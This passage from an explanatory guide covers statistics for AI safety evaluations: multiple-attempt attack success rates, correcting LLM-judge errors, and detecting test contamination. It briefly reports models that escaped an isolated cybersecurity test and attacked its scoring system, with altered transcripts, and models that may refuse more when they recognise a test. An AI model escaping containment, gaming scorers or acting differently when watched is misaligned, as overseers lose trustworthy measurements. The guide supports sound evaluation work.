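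### Choices that leave no trace

A tester can also try several ways of running the same evaluation and report only one. With three possible judges, two ways to count partial help, and a choice of whether to use a system prompt, the invented report has 12 possible versions. The option to drop certain prompts would add more. Even an honest tester can do this, because each choice may seem reasonable and people more easily accept a choice that gives the result they expect.

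*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to estimate numbers close to one just seen, by simulating 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question content and other settings. The estimated effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. This was not a safety evaluation, and some combinations address different questions. But a safety tester makes many of the same choices and can run each extra version in seconds for pennies.

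Stopping when the result looks good also adds hidden comparisons. Suppose a developer sends the prompts to two models in five equal batches, runs a test after each batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If the models are equally safe, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, or to about 19% with ten batches. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of prompts in advance, or by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five checks. Stopping once the confidence interval reaches a preset width, as Ortin's reporting standard suggests, is much less likely to cause a false positive, because the width depends little on which model looks safer.

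### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting its result. If an LLM judge grades the responses, they also specify its version and instructions. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development, because a prompt they chose from fifteen may be the one that happened to give the expected result.

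The procedure can take little effort. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts for each part of the study in a file before generating any data. Software computed a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and rechecked it at every update. If the team later found a flaw in a criterion, they kept the original file as the reference for the experiments already run under it.

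A fingerprint proves that nobody changed the plan, but not that the plan was written before the evaluation was run. Anyone with access to a released model can run the evaluation privately, keep the version that works and then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the full procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance.

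They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect, using 20 models and 11 configurations. One task was to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The other was to judge which of two days' food had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Of the configurations that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% on the first task and 72.7% on the second failed to do so on the next model. In a preregistered trial, six of seven failed. However, the threshold for a false effect was low. On the calorie task it was 53% of 100 pairs, which a fair coin would reach 31% of the time, so some of these effects were probably noise that would have disappeared in any new test.

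A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for the next one, but new prompts can serve the same purpose if someone outside the development team writes them after the developer registers the plan.

### More attempts change what the rate measures

Attack tests often allow several attempts at each harmful request and count a success if any of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

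1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. One well-known attack paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival GCG, but its method had 392 answers per request to choose from and GCG had one. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

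Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated part of that experiment, drawing 49 answers per request under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for single answers stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with the temperature because the successes were spread over more requests. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% with either one attempt or 49. But if every request succeeds a fifth of the time, going from one attempt to 49 raises the rate from 20% to almost 100%.

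For this reason, a reviewer can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate without results for each prompt. Putting the average rate into the formula gives only an upper limit. In the invented report, the new model complied with 6% of prompts when each was tried once. With ten attempts, the rate could range from 6%, if the same 12 prompts always succeed, to 46%, if every prompt has a 6% chance of succeeding on each attempt. The rate would be 12% if 24 prompts succeed half the time and the others never do.

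Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Beyer and colleagues point out that this inflates the results of many-attempt attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and its errors are independent, a model that always refuses will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts. They recommend checking the reported successes by hand and comparing attacks at the same budget or by the effort needed to reach the same success rate.

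A comparison can be unfair even when the budgets are equal. Some papers pick the single attack wording that did best across all the prompts and report its result on those same prompts, which introduces the same kind of luck as choosing the best checkpoint. The prompts may also not measure what their label describes. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from one study against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two.

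Comparisons between categories of harm are rarely valid, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. If a model complied with more fraud prompts than weapons prompts, its developer couldn't conclude that the model is weaker against fraud, since the fraud prompts may be milder.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. A developer should state the number of attempts next to each rate and keep the result of every attempt, so that a reviewer can work out the rate for any smaller number of attempts.

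## Correcting for errors made by an automated grader

An LLM judge graded all 400 answers in the invented report, and the developer does not mention checking its grades. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly compliant answers that it flags as compliant, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of refusals that it flags by mistake. If a model's true compliance rate is t, then

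observed rate = sensitivity × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t)

Suppose both models really comply with 5% of the prompts. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its false-positive rate is 5.8% on the old model's refusals and 1.6% on the new model's.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant answers | 10 | 10 |
| Compliant answers that the judge flags | 9 | 9 |
| Refusals | 190 | 190 |
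| Refusals that the judge flags | 11 | 3 |
| Reported compliance rate | 20 of 200 (10%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

The models are equally safe, and the judge's errors create the whole 4-point gap. This could happen if the judge tends to misgrade long refusals that discuss the topic as partial help, and the new model writes shorter refusals.

A reviewer can easily test for this by asking someone to read the 32 flagged answers without knowing which model wrote them. In this example, the reader would find nine compliant answers from each model. To find compliant answers that the judge missed, someone would also have to read a random sample of the other 368.

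### How much safety judges disagree

Differences of this size between judges are common. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) regraded 898 outputs from AI agents with two other judges. The study's main judge, GPT-4o mini, had put compliance 13 to 28 points higher than the other two did, and the gap was largest on outputs from GPT models. Beyer and colleagues also found that switching between common judges changed the attack success rate by different amounts for the four models they compared, even though all four derived from Mistral 7B.

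Automated graders can flag similar percentages of answers but disagree about which ones to flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers, but their pairwise kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.47 to 0.66.

How often automated judges agree also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on the same answers from GPT-4o mini. On English requests about violence, crime and similar harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer was safe, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60. On requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was −0.04, no better than chance. Most of the judges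 called nearly all of this advice safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. A statistical correction can't settle a disagreement about what counts as harm, so the developer has to define harm before grading starts.

Two automated judges can make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with human grades would reveal. Some studies still present agreement between two judges as validation. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.90 between Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on 140 answers.

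*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on attack tests. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges then graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and did only slightly better than chance. On some types of request they were almost unanimous but wrong. In one comparison of attacks, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

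The "coin flip" figure would be too pessimistic for an ordinary refusal test. The study included only answers that a first judge had already flagged, and these are harder to grade than the plain refusals that make up most of a refusal test. We also can't estimate sensitivity from this study, because people didn't label any of the answers that the first judge had rated safe.

### The simple correction

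Solving the first equation for the true rate gives

t = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The corrected rate for the old model is (0.10 − 0.058)/(0.90 − 0.058), or 5.0%, and for the new one it is (0.06 − 0.016)/(0.90 − 0.016), also 5.0%.

False positives matter most when the true compliance rate is low, because nearly all the answers are then refusals. A judge with the old model's error rates would overestimate the rate for any model that actually complies with less than about 37% of prompts.

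The developer must estimate the error rates separately for each model. If the developer used the average false-positive rate of 3.7% for both models, the corrected rates would be 7.3% and 2.7%, and the headline would change from "40% safer" to "63% safer". Using the same error rates for both models keeps the false gap between them, then widens it by dividing it by a number smaller than 1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows on real data that a correction using the same error rates for both models can be badly wrong. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions with known answers. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points lower, and the shared correction put it 33 points lower, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran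 from 64 points lower to 53 points higher. This case was extreme because the judge's sensitivity on Gemma's answers was only 9 points above its false-positive rate. But on mathematics questions, where the judges were much better and the models almost equal, the shared correction still produced a difference that did not exist.

The error rates are estimates too, and an honest interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

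[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where p is the observed rate on n answers, s the sensitivity, and f the false-positive rate. People have labelled m₀ refusals and m₁ compliant answers to estimate f and s. With 100 refusals and 20 compliant answers labelled for each model, the old model's standard error rises from 2.1 points to 3.7 and the new model's from 1.7 to 2.4. Treating the two estimates as independent, the interval for the corrected gap extends about 8.5 points either side of zero.

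At low compliance rates, it may be better to use the human labels to grade a random sample directly. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected judge is more precise than direct grading with the same number of labels. To meet it, a judge that is equally accurate on refusals and compliant answers must be right about 96% of the time when the true compliance rate is 5%, and 99% of the time when it is 1%, even if the judge can grade unlimited answers.

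A reviewer should also check the denominators of published error rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared its judge with human grades on 270 answers and reported a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which is 10 wrong flags divided by all 270 answers. The correction formula needs the share of safe answers that were wrongly flagged. The paper's other figures imply that only about 76 answers were safe, so that share is about 13%.

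### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many machine predictions with a smaller set of true measurements, without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are. In a safety test, the judge grades every answer, then people grade a random subset without seeing the judge's grades. The judge's rate on that subset minus the people's rate estimates the judge's bias. The tester subtracts this estimate from the judge's rate on the remaining answers.

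Suppose the developer runs a larger test with 2,000 independent prompts, and people grade a random 200 of the old model's answers. The judge flags 10% of the answers as compliant, both in this subset and among the other 1,800. In the subset, people find 10 compliant answers and the judge flags 20, so the judge's estimated bias is 5 percentage points and the corrected rate is 10% − 5% = 5%.

The judge and the people disagree on 12 of the 200 answers (11 false alarms and one miss). The variance of the difference between their grades is therefore 12/200 − 0.05², or 0.0575, and the standard error of the corrected rate is

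√(0.0575/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/1,800) = 1.84 points

That is worse than the 1.54 points from using the 200 human grades and ignoring the judge. An improved version, PPI++, solves this by giving the judge a weight w:

corrected rate = people's rate + w × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the subset)

The basic method uses a weight of w = 1, and w = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that the right weight makes it at least as precise as the human grades alone. Here the best weight is 0.4.

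| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 answers | 10% | 0.67 | 8.7% to 11.3% |
| People alone, 200 answers | 5% | 1.54 | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Combined, w = 1 | 5% | 1.84 | 1.4% to 8.6% |
| Combined, w = 0.4 | 5% | 1.25 | 2.5% to 7.5% |

The interval based on the judge's grades alone is the narrowest, and the only one that excludes the true rate. The weighted estimate is as precise as an estimate from about 300 human grades. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a squared correlation of 0.4 between the judge's grades and the human grades makes each human label as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge, while below 0.2 the judge is hardly worth using. The squared correlation in this example is 0.37.

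To compare two models, people should grade both models' answers to the same random prompts. If the judge's bias is 5 points on the old model and 1 point on the new one, correcting for it reduces the reported gap of 4 points to zero. The invented report has only 400 answers, so people could grade them all.

In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval. On the mathematics questions, all of its intervals included the true difference. PPI++ is the best of the methods Fiedler tried, but a tester with a very poor judge should find a better judge before trusting any correction.

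### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often compare a judge's grades with people's grades on a small sample, report high agreement and then analyse the judge's raw grades. In the invented example, the judge would agree with people on 384 of the 400 answers, or 96%. Kappa would be 0.67, which by a common convention counts as "substantial agreement". The judge's errors would still account for the entire gap.

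Arawjo, whose simulations of small-sample intervals came up earlier, also simulated how nine common statistical tests perform on an automated judge's scores. Arawjo ran each test 200 times in each of 2,046 situations with no true difference between the groups. The situations varied in the number of items, the number of human labels, and the judge's random noise and bias. The bias imitated known faults, such as a preference for longer answers. Tests on the raw judge scores often found differences that didn't exist. With prediction-powered corrections, the false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

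On five-point ratings, several agreement measures were most misleading when they were high. The risk of a false positive peaked at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, often called "almost perfect", and returned to 5% only above 0.99. A likely reason is that noise in a judge's ratings masks its bias. As the noise falls, agreement rises, but the test becomes more likely to detect any remaining bias towards one group as a "difference". The problem did not occur with a simulated unbiased judge.

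For yes-or-no grades, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These percentages depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they show what can happen, not how often it happens in published work.

Arawjo also gives an example with real grades. Six judges from different providers scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with human graders on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), as did three of the six pairs of topics after Holm's correction. The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic too generously and another slightly too harshly. After a prediction-powered correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo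 picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are.

Kappa also depends on how common compliant answers are. With its error rates on the old model's answers, the judge has a kappa of 0.57 when 5% of answers are compliant, but 0.84 when half are. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one human grader on a sample that deliberately included extra unsafe answers. A reader shouldn't expect the same figure on a test where unsafe answers are rare. It is more useful to report the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model, with the number of labels used to estimate each rate.

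### Getting the human labels right

Prediction-powered inference works only if the tester chooses the answers for human grading at random from the test. If people grade only the answers that look interesting, or only those that the judge flagged, the estimated bias won't apply to the rest. Testers can include more flagged answers, but they must weight the results to undo the oversampling. They also need to keep these labels separate from any they used to improve the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the labelled answers than it is on the others.

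Lee and colleagues show that the simple correction can use labels from a different test, even one with a different share of compliant answers, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. When the labels come from another model's answers, Fiedler's results are a reason to doubt that the error rates are the same. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a statistical model that estimates how a grader's scores depend on which model wrote the answer.

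Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition. Those numbers are too low for rare behaviour. If a model complies with 5% of prompts, a random sample of 15 answers has a 46% chance of containing no compliant answer, and a sample of 30 has a 21% chance. The judge may then agree with people on every label, and the correction would change nothing. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items, one false positive and one false negative, so that the interval reflects some uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

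Human graders make mistakes too, so their grades are an imperfect standard. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed with a kappa of 0.69. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.76 between pairs of people and 0.71 between people and the judge. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that its judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. These results suggest that a judge can be about as consistent as a person on some tasks.

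Every correction described here treats the human grades as correct. If people wrongly mark 2% of refusals as compliant, a true compliance rate of 5% will be measured as about 6.9%, and more labels from the same graders would not fix it. Hiding the models' names makes graders less likely to favour one model, and having two people grade each answer shows where the definition of compliance is unclear.

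## Checking whether the model has seen the test

Suppose a model can solve half the items of a certain kind without having seen them before. A capability test has 300 such items, and the model has memorised 60 of them, with their answers, from its training data. It gets those 60 right plus half of the other 240, for a score of 180 out of 300, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54.5% to 65.5%, so it excludes the true figure of 50%.

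The interval accounts only for chance. Contamination is a bias, so the model would also score 10 points too high on a larger test if a fifth of the items had leaked. A tester who knew which 60 items had leaked could score only the other 240 and get 50%, give or take 6 points, but usually nobody outside the company knows which items leaked.

A model won't necessarily memorise every test item that leaks. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure in a randomised experiment with 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Only a private record showed which answer was right, so a model that hadn't seen the record could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the records for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Seeing the record raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming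 language. Even after 64 exposures to each record, no model got more than 36% of the exposed tasks right. If a fifth of a test's items leaked and exposure raised accuracy on those items by 10.7 points, the overall score would rise by about 2 points.

Singh trained each version once, so the published intervals don't include variation between training seeds. The effect varied threefold across four combinations of model and language, so a tester can't calculate a correction from the share of leaked items.

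### Leaks that make a model look safer

Leaked answers to a test of dangerous capabilities make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. But if a refusal test includes harmful prompts that the model was trained to refuse, the model will look safer than it is on new prompts.

Suppose the new model's refusal training included 80 of the 200 prompts in the invented report, and the model refused all 80. Its 12 compliant answers then came from the other 120 prompts, a rate of 10%, with a Wilson interval of 5.8% to 16.7%. The old model's overall rate was also 10%, but a fair comparison would use its rate on the same 120 prompts.

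The item-level data limit what that rate could be. Both models complied with eight of the prompts, which must be among the 120 because the new model complied with none of the other 80. The 12 prompts that only the old model complied with could be in either group.

| Prompts failed only by the old model that were in refusal training | Old model on the 120 others | New model on the 120 others |
|---|---|---|
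| 0 of 12 | 20 (16.7%) | 12 (10%) |
| 8 of 12 | 12 (10%) | 12 (10%) |
| 12 of 12 | 8 (6.7%) | 12 (10%) |

In the top row, the new model is still "40% safer". In the bottom row, it is worse than the old one on prompts it wasn't trained on. If the developer chose the training prompts because the old model had failed them, the bottom row is probably closer to the truth.

The developer should also remove whole scenarios rather than single wordings. In Singh's experiment, exposure raised accuracy on reworded tasks by 3.2 to 10.3 points, almost as much as on the originals. So if refusal training included one wording of a scenario, the other four wordings are contaminated too.

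Such overlaps are easy to create by accident. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open model, lists public training sets that contain more than 5% of a test's items. WildJailbreak, a safety training set, contained 6.3% of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, contained 9.4% of HarmBench and 90.3% of a set of jailbreaks called Do-Anything-Now. Chat logs contain test items because people paste known jailbreaks into chatbots. The Tulu team removed the overlapping items from some of these sets and left the others out of training.

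Some datasets are used for both training and testing. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained a model on safety text drawn partly from BeaverTails and also used BeaverTails to measure refusals. They found the overlap, labelled the full test as contaminated, and reported their main results without the shared prompts. New benchmarks can also contain old items, since 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

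### Looking for traces of a leak

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap search | The training data | Translations and loose paraphrases |
| Canary string | A marker in the test files before publication | Copies without the marker |
| Item-order test | The model's word probabilities and a fixed published order | Items that the developer shuffled or used singly |
| Likelihood test | Word probabilities and similar unseen items | Leaks that later training hides |
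| Reworded items | Rewordings as hard as the originals | Knowledge that carries over to the rewording |
| New matched items | Unpublished items of the same difficulty | Small leaks, unless the sets are large |

An overlap search looks for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. *InvThink* (2025), which presents a safety-training method, found no 13-word sequences shared between its training data and the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT. This is reassuring about long prompts, but the search can't flag prompts shorter than 13 words. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a finer search that used 8-word windows and flagged an item if more than half of its text matched. A second model was then used to find passages with a similar meaning.

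A search for matching words can miss overlap when the test items have been translated. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a filter for harmful prompts, reports a 27.1% overlap between the filter's training data and a Russian test set, but 0.07% for the English version of the same items.

Overlap also doesn't prove that a score is inflated. The same paper found that about 418 of the 1,964 prompts (21.3%) in another test, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed the filter's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. However, the "clean" score still included more than 200 overlapping prompts that a stricter check would have removed.

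A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a test's creators put in its files. Developers can then filter any document containing the string out of their training data, and an auditor can check whether a model can complete it. If it can, the model has almost certainly trained on a file containing the string, but a model that fails this check may still have trained on copies of the test items without the string.

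The item-order test works because most tests have no natural order. A model that was never trained on the file should therefore assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If the published order is more probable than all 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 100. Singh notes that this kind of test has an exact false-positive guarantee, which is rare among detection methods. The test works poorly for refusal training, because developers usually mix the prompts with other data.

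Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, so likelihood tests check for unusually high probabilities on the test items. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical detectors on models with known training data. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 tests, or 60%. In one set of 32 tests, the CoDeC detector flagged every dataset, including the 16 that the model hadn't trained on. The best detector, LLM Dataset Inference, got 28 of the 32 right, but it compares the suspect items with unseen ones, so it raises false alarms when the two sets differ in style or content. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable evidence.

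Later training can hide the signs that a model has seen test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained a model on half the questions from six tests, which raised its average score by 8.8 points. Several likelihood methods could then tell a leaked question from a clean one about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After a short period of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on clean questions, these methods became less accurate, but the model still scored 5 points higher than one given the same training without the leak. When the leak came at the last stage of training, most detectors did little better than guessing. If a likelihood test finds no leak, that is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model hasn't seen the questions.

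Testers can also reword each item and compare the model's results on the two versions. *LastingBench* (2025) describes one such method, PaCoST, which checks whether a model is significantly more confident on the originals. Pairing the items makes the comparison precise, but it can still miss most of a leak's effect. In one of Singh's experiments, exposure raised accuracy by 10.7 points on the original tasks and 10.3 on the reworded ones, so a tester comparing the two would have found a gap of about 0.4 points.

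Ulurmak and Kurban point out that no single method covers every kind of contamination. Nor can any method certify that a test will stay clean. Unlike an outside auditor, the developer in the invented report can search its own refusal training data for the 200 prompts. It should then report both models' rates on the scenarios that have no match in that data.

### Comparing old items with new ones

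Testing the model on new items gives the most direct evidence of how much a leak changed its score. In the 300-item example, the model would score about 50% on 300 new items, compared with 60% on the published ones. Because the two sets contain different items, the tester needs the unpaired formula, which gives a standard error for the gap of √((0.24 + 0.25)/300), or 4.0 points. The 95% interval for the gap is 2.1 to 17.9 points, which excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

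A model may also score lower on the new items because they are harder, in which case models that never saw the old items will score lower too. A control model that can't have seen either set, for example because its training ended before both were published, shows how much harder the new items are. The tester subtracts the control model's change in score from the suspect model's change to correct for difficulty.

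Suppose the developer in the invented report writes 200 new prompts, and the old model's training ended before the original prompts came out.

| | Published prompts | New prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| Old model, if the new prompts are equally hard | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Old model, if the new prompts are harder | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

If the old model's rate stays at 10%, the estimated effect of the leak is 4 points. If that rate rises to 14%, the estimated effect is zero, and the new model is still 4 points better on prompts that neither model has seen.

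The tester takes the difference between the models on each prompt, averages the differences within each set, and subtracts one average from the other. If the differences vary as much in both sets as they did in the original test, the standard error of the result is √(2 × 0.0784/200), or 2.8 points. A 4-point estimate would then have an interval of −1.5 to 9.5 points, before correcting for clusters. Detecting a leak of that size with 80% power would take about 770 independent prompts in each set.

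The calculation also assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which may be wrong. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety test and ran 14 models on both versions with the same judge. On a scale where 1 means refusing everything, Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.90 to 0.91. Half of the new prompts included a preamble that appeals to authority, a jailbreak technique that may work better on some models than others, so Kimi K2's drop doesn't show that it had memorised which old prompts to refuse. The paper doesn't claim that the old prompts had leaked. Separate scores for the new prompts without the preamble would have made the comparison more informative.

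Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found larger drops in filters that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and LlamaGuard scores well on harmless prompts because it lets almost everything through. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point drop came from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set.

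The mixture doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, since its accuracy on harmful prompts alone fell from about 91% to about 30%. But the new prompts set their requests in professional contexts, such as a supposed vendor asking how to access a database, while many of the public prompts were blunt. Young acknowledges that this difference in style could explain the gap and that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

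Rankings can also change for reasons other than leakage. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) ranked 24 models on nine existing safety tests and separately on newly generated prompts. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.016. Two of the nine tests measured offensive language instead of refusals, and without them the correlation rose to 0.67. *SSP-Bench* also selected its new prompts partly for difficulty, so a lower score on them would not by itself indicate a leak.

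### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI uses coding tests to track dangerous capabilities under its safety policy, so an inflated score could affect a safety decision.

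To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had up to 15 turns to vary its questions, so it could have revealed the answer while asking. OpenAI used another model to check whether this had happened in the strongest examples.

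The test also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct fixes, for example because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. If no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added.

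A less contaminated test can still be a poor measure. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which it had found fewer and milder leaks, but withdrew that advice in a later post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken.

### Finding the answers and recognising the test

An agent can find the answers during the evaluation, even if they were never in its training data. They may be on the web or in the test environment itself, for instance in a project's version history. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this acquired contamination. Because it depends on what happens in a particular run, the creators of a test can't rule it out in advance. A reviewer should ask whether the agent had internet access and whether anyone read the transcripts.

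Isolating the agent from the internet may not be enough. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. The operator first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring system. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, so transcripts alone can't show that the isolation held.

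Even if a model has never seen a prompt, it may recognise that the prompt comes from an evaluation, perhaps because it is short, blunt and without context. Angulo and colleagues don't count this as contamination, because recognition gives the model no information about the answers. But if the model refuses more often when it recognises a test, its compliance rate on the test will be lower than the rate users would see. New prompts don't remove this bias if they look as artificial as the old ones.

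A tester can check whether a model behaves differently when a request looks like a test by sending each request in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing the results. The two forms should differ only in cues such as placeholder names or grading instructions. If the realistic form also gives the user a plausible reason for asking, that reason could explain a higher compliance rate. The requests should be unpublished, since the model might recognise one it has seen before.

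### Private tests and outside checking

Keeping a test private prevents its items from entering training data, but only while they stay private. Sending the prompts to a company's own service gives the company a copy. Angulo and colleagues also argue that a private test closes only one of five routes to contamination. If a private medical test is based on published case reports, for example, a model may have learnt the answers from the reports.

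Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. Chouldechova and colleagues also needed the text of the "political activities" prompts to check them against OpenAI's policy.

A random split keeps some of the benefits of both. Before publication, the test's creators randomly divide the scenarios into two halves, publish one and give the other to an organisation independent of the developers. The halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so a later gap between a model's scores on them is good evidence of contamination, even without a control model. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% with 80% power requires about 385 independent items in each half.

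Outsiders can check the published half for faults, and because the split was random, their findings also apply to the private half. If they examine 50 randomly chosen items and find no faults, the fault rate in the whole pool is probably below 5.8%, by the same calculation as for 50 clean trials. The creators will need to replace private items as they leak or become too easy. Keeping some of the same private items in every edition would let them compare scores from different years.

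This arrangement is unsuitable for items that would help someone cause serious harm. For those, the creators could let outside reviewers read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults they find.

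## What statistical referees achieved in medical journals

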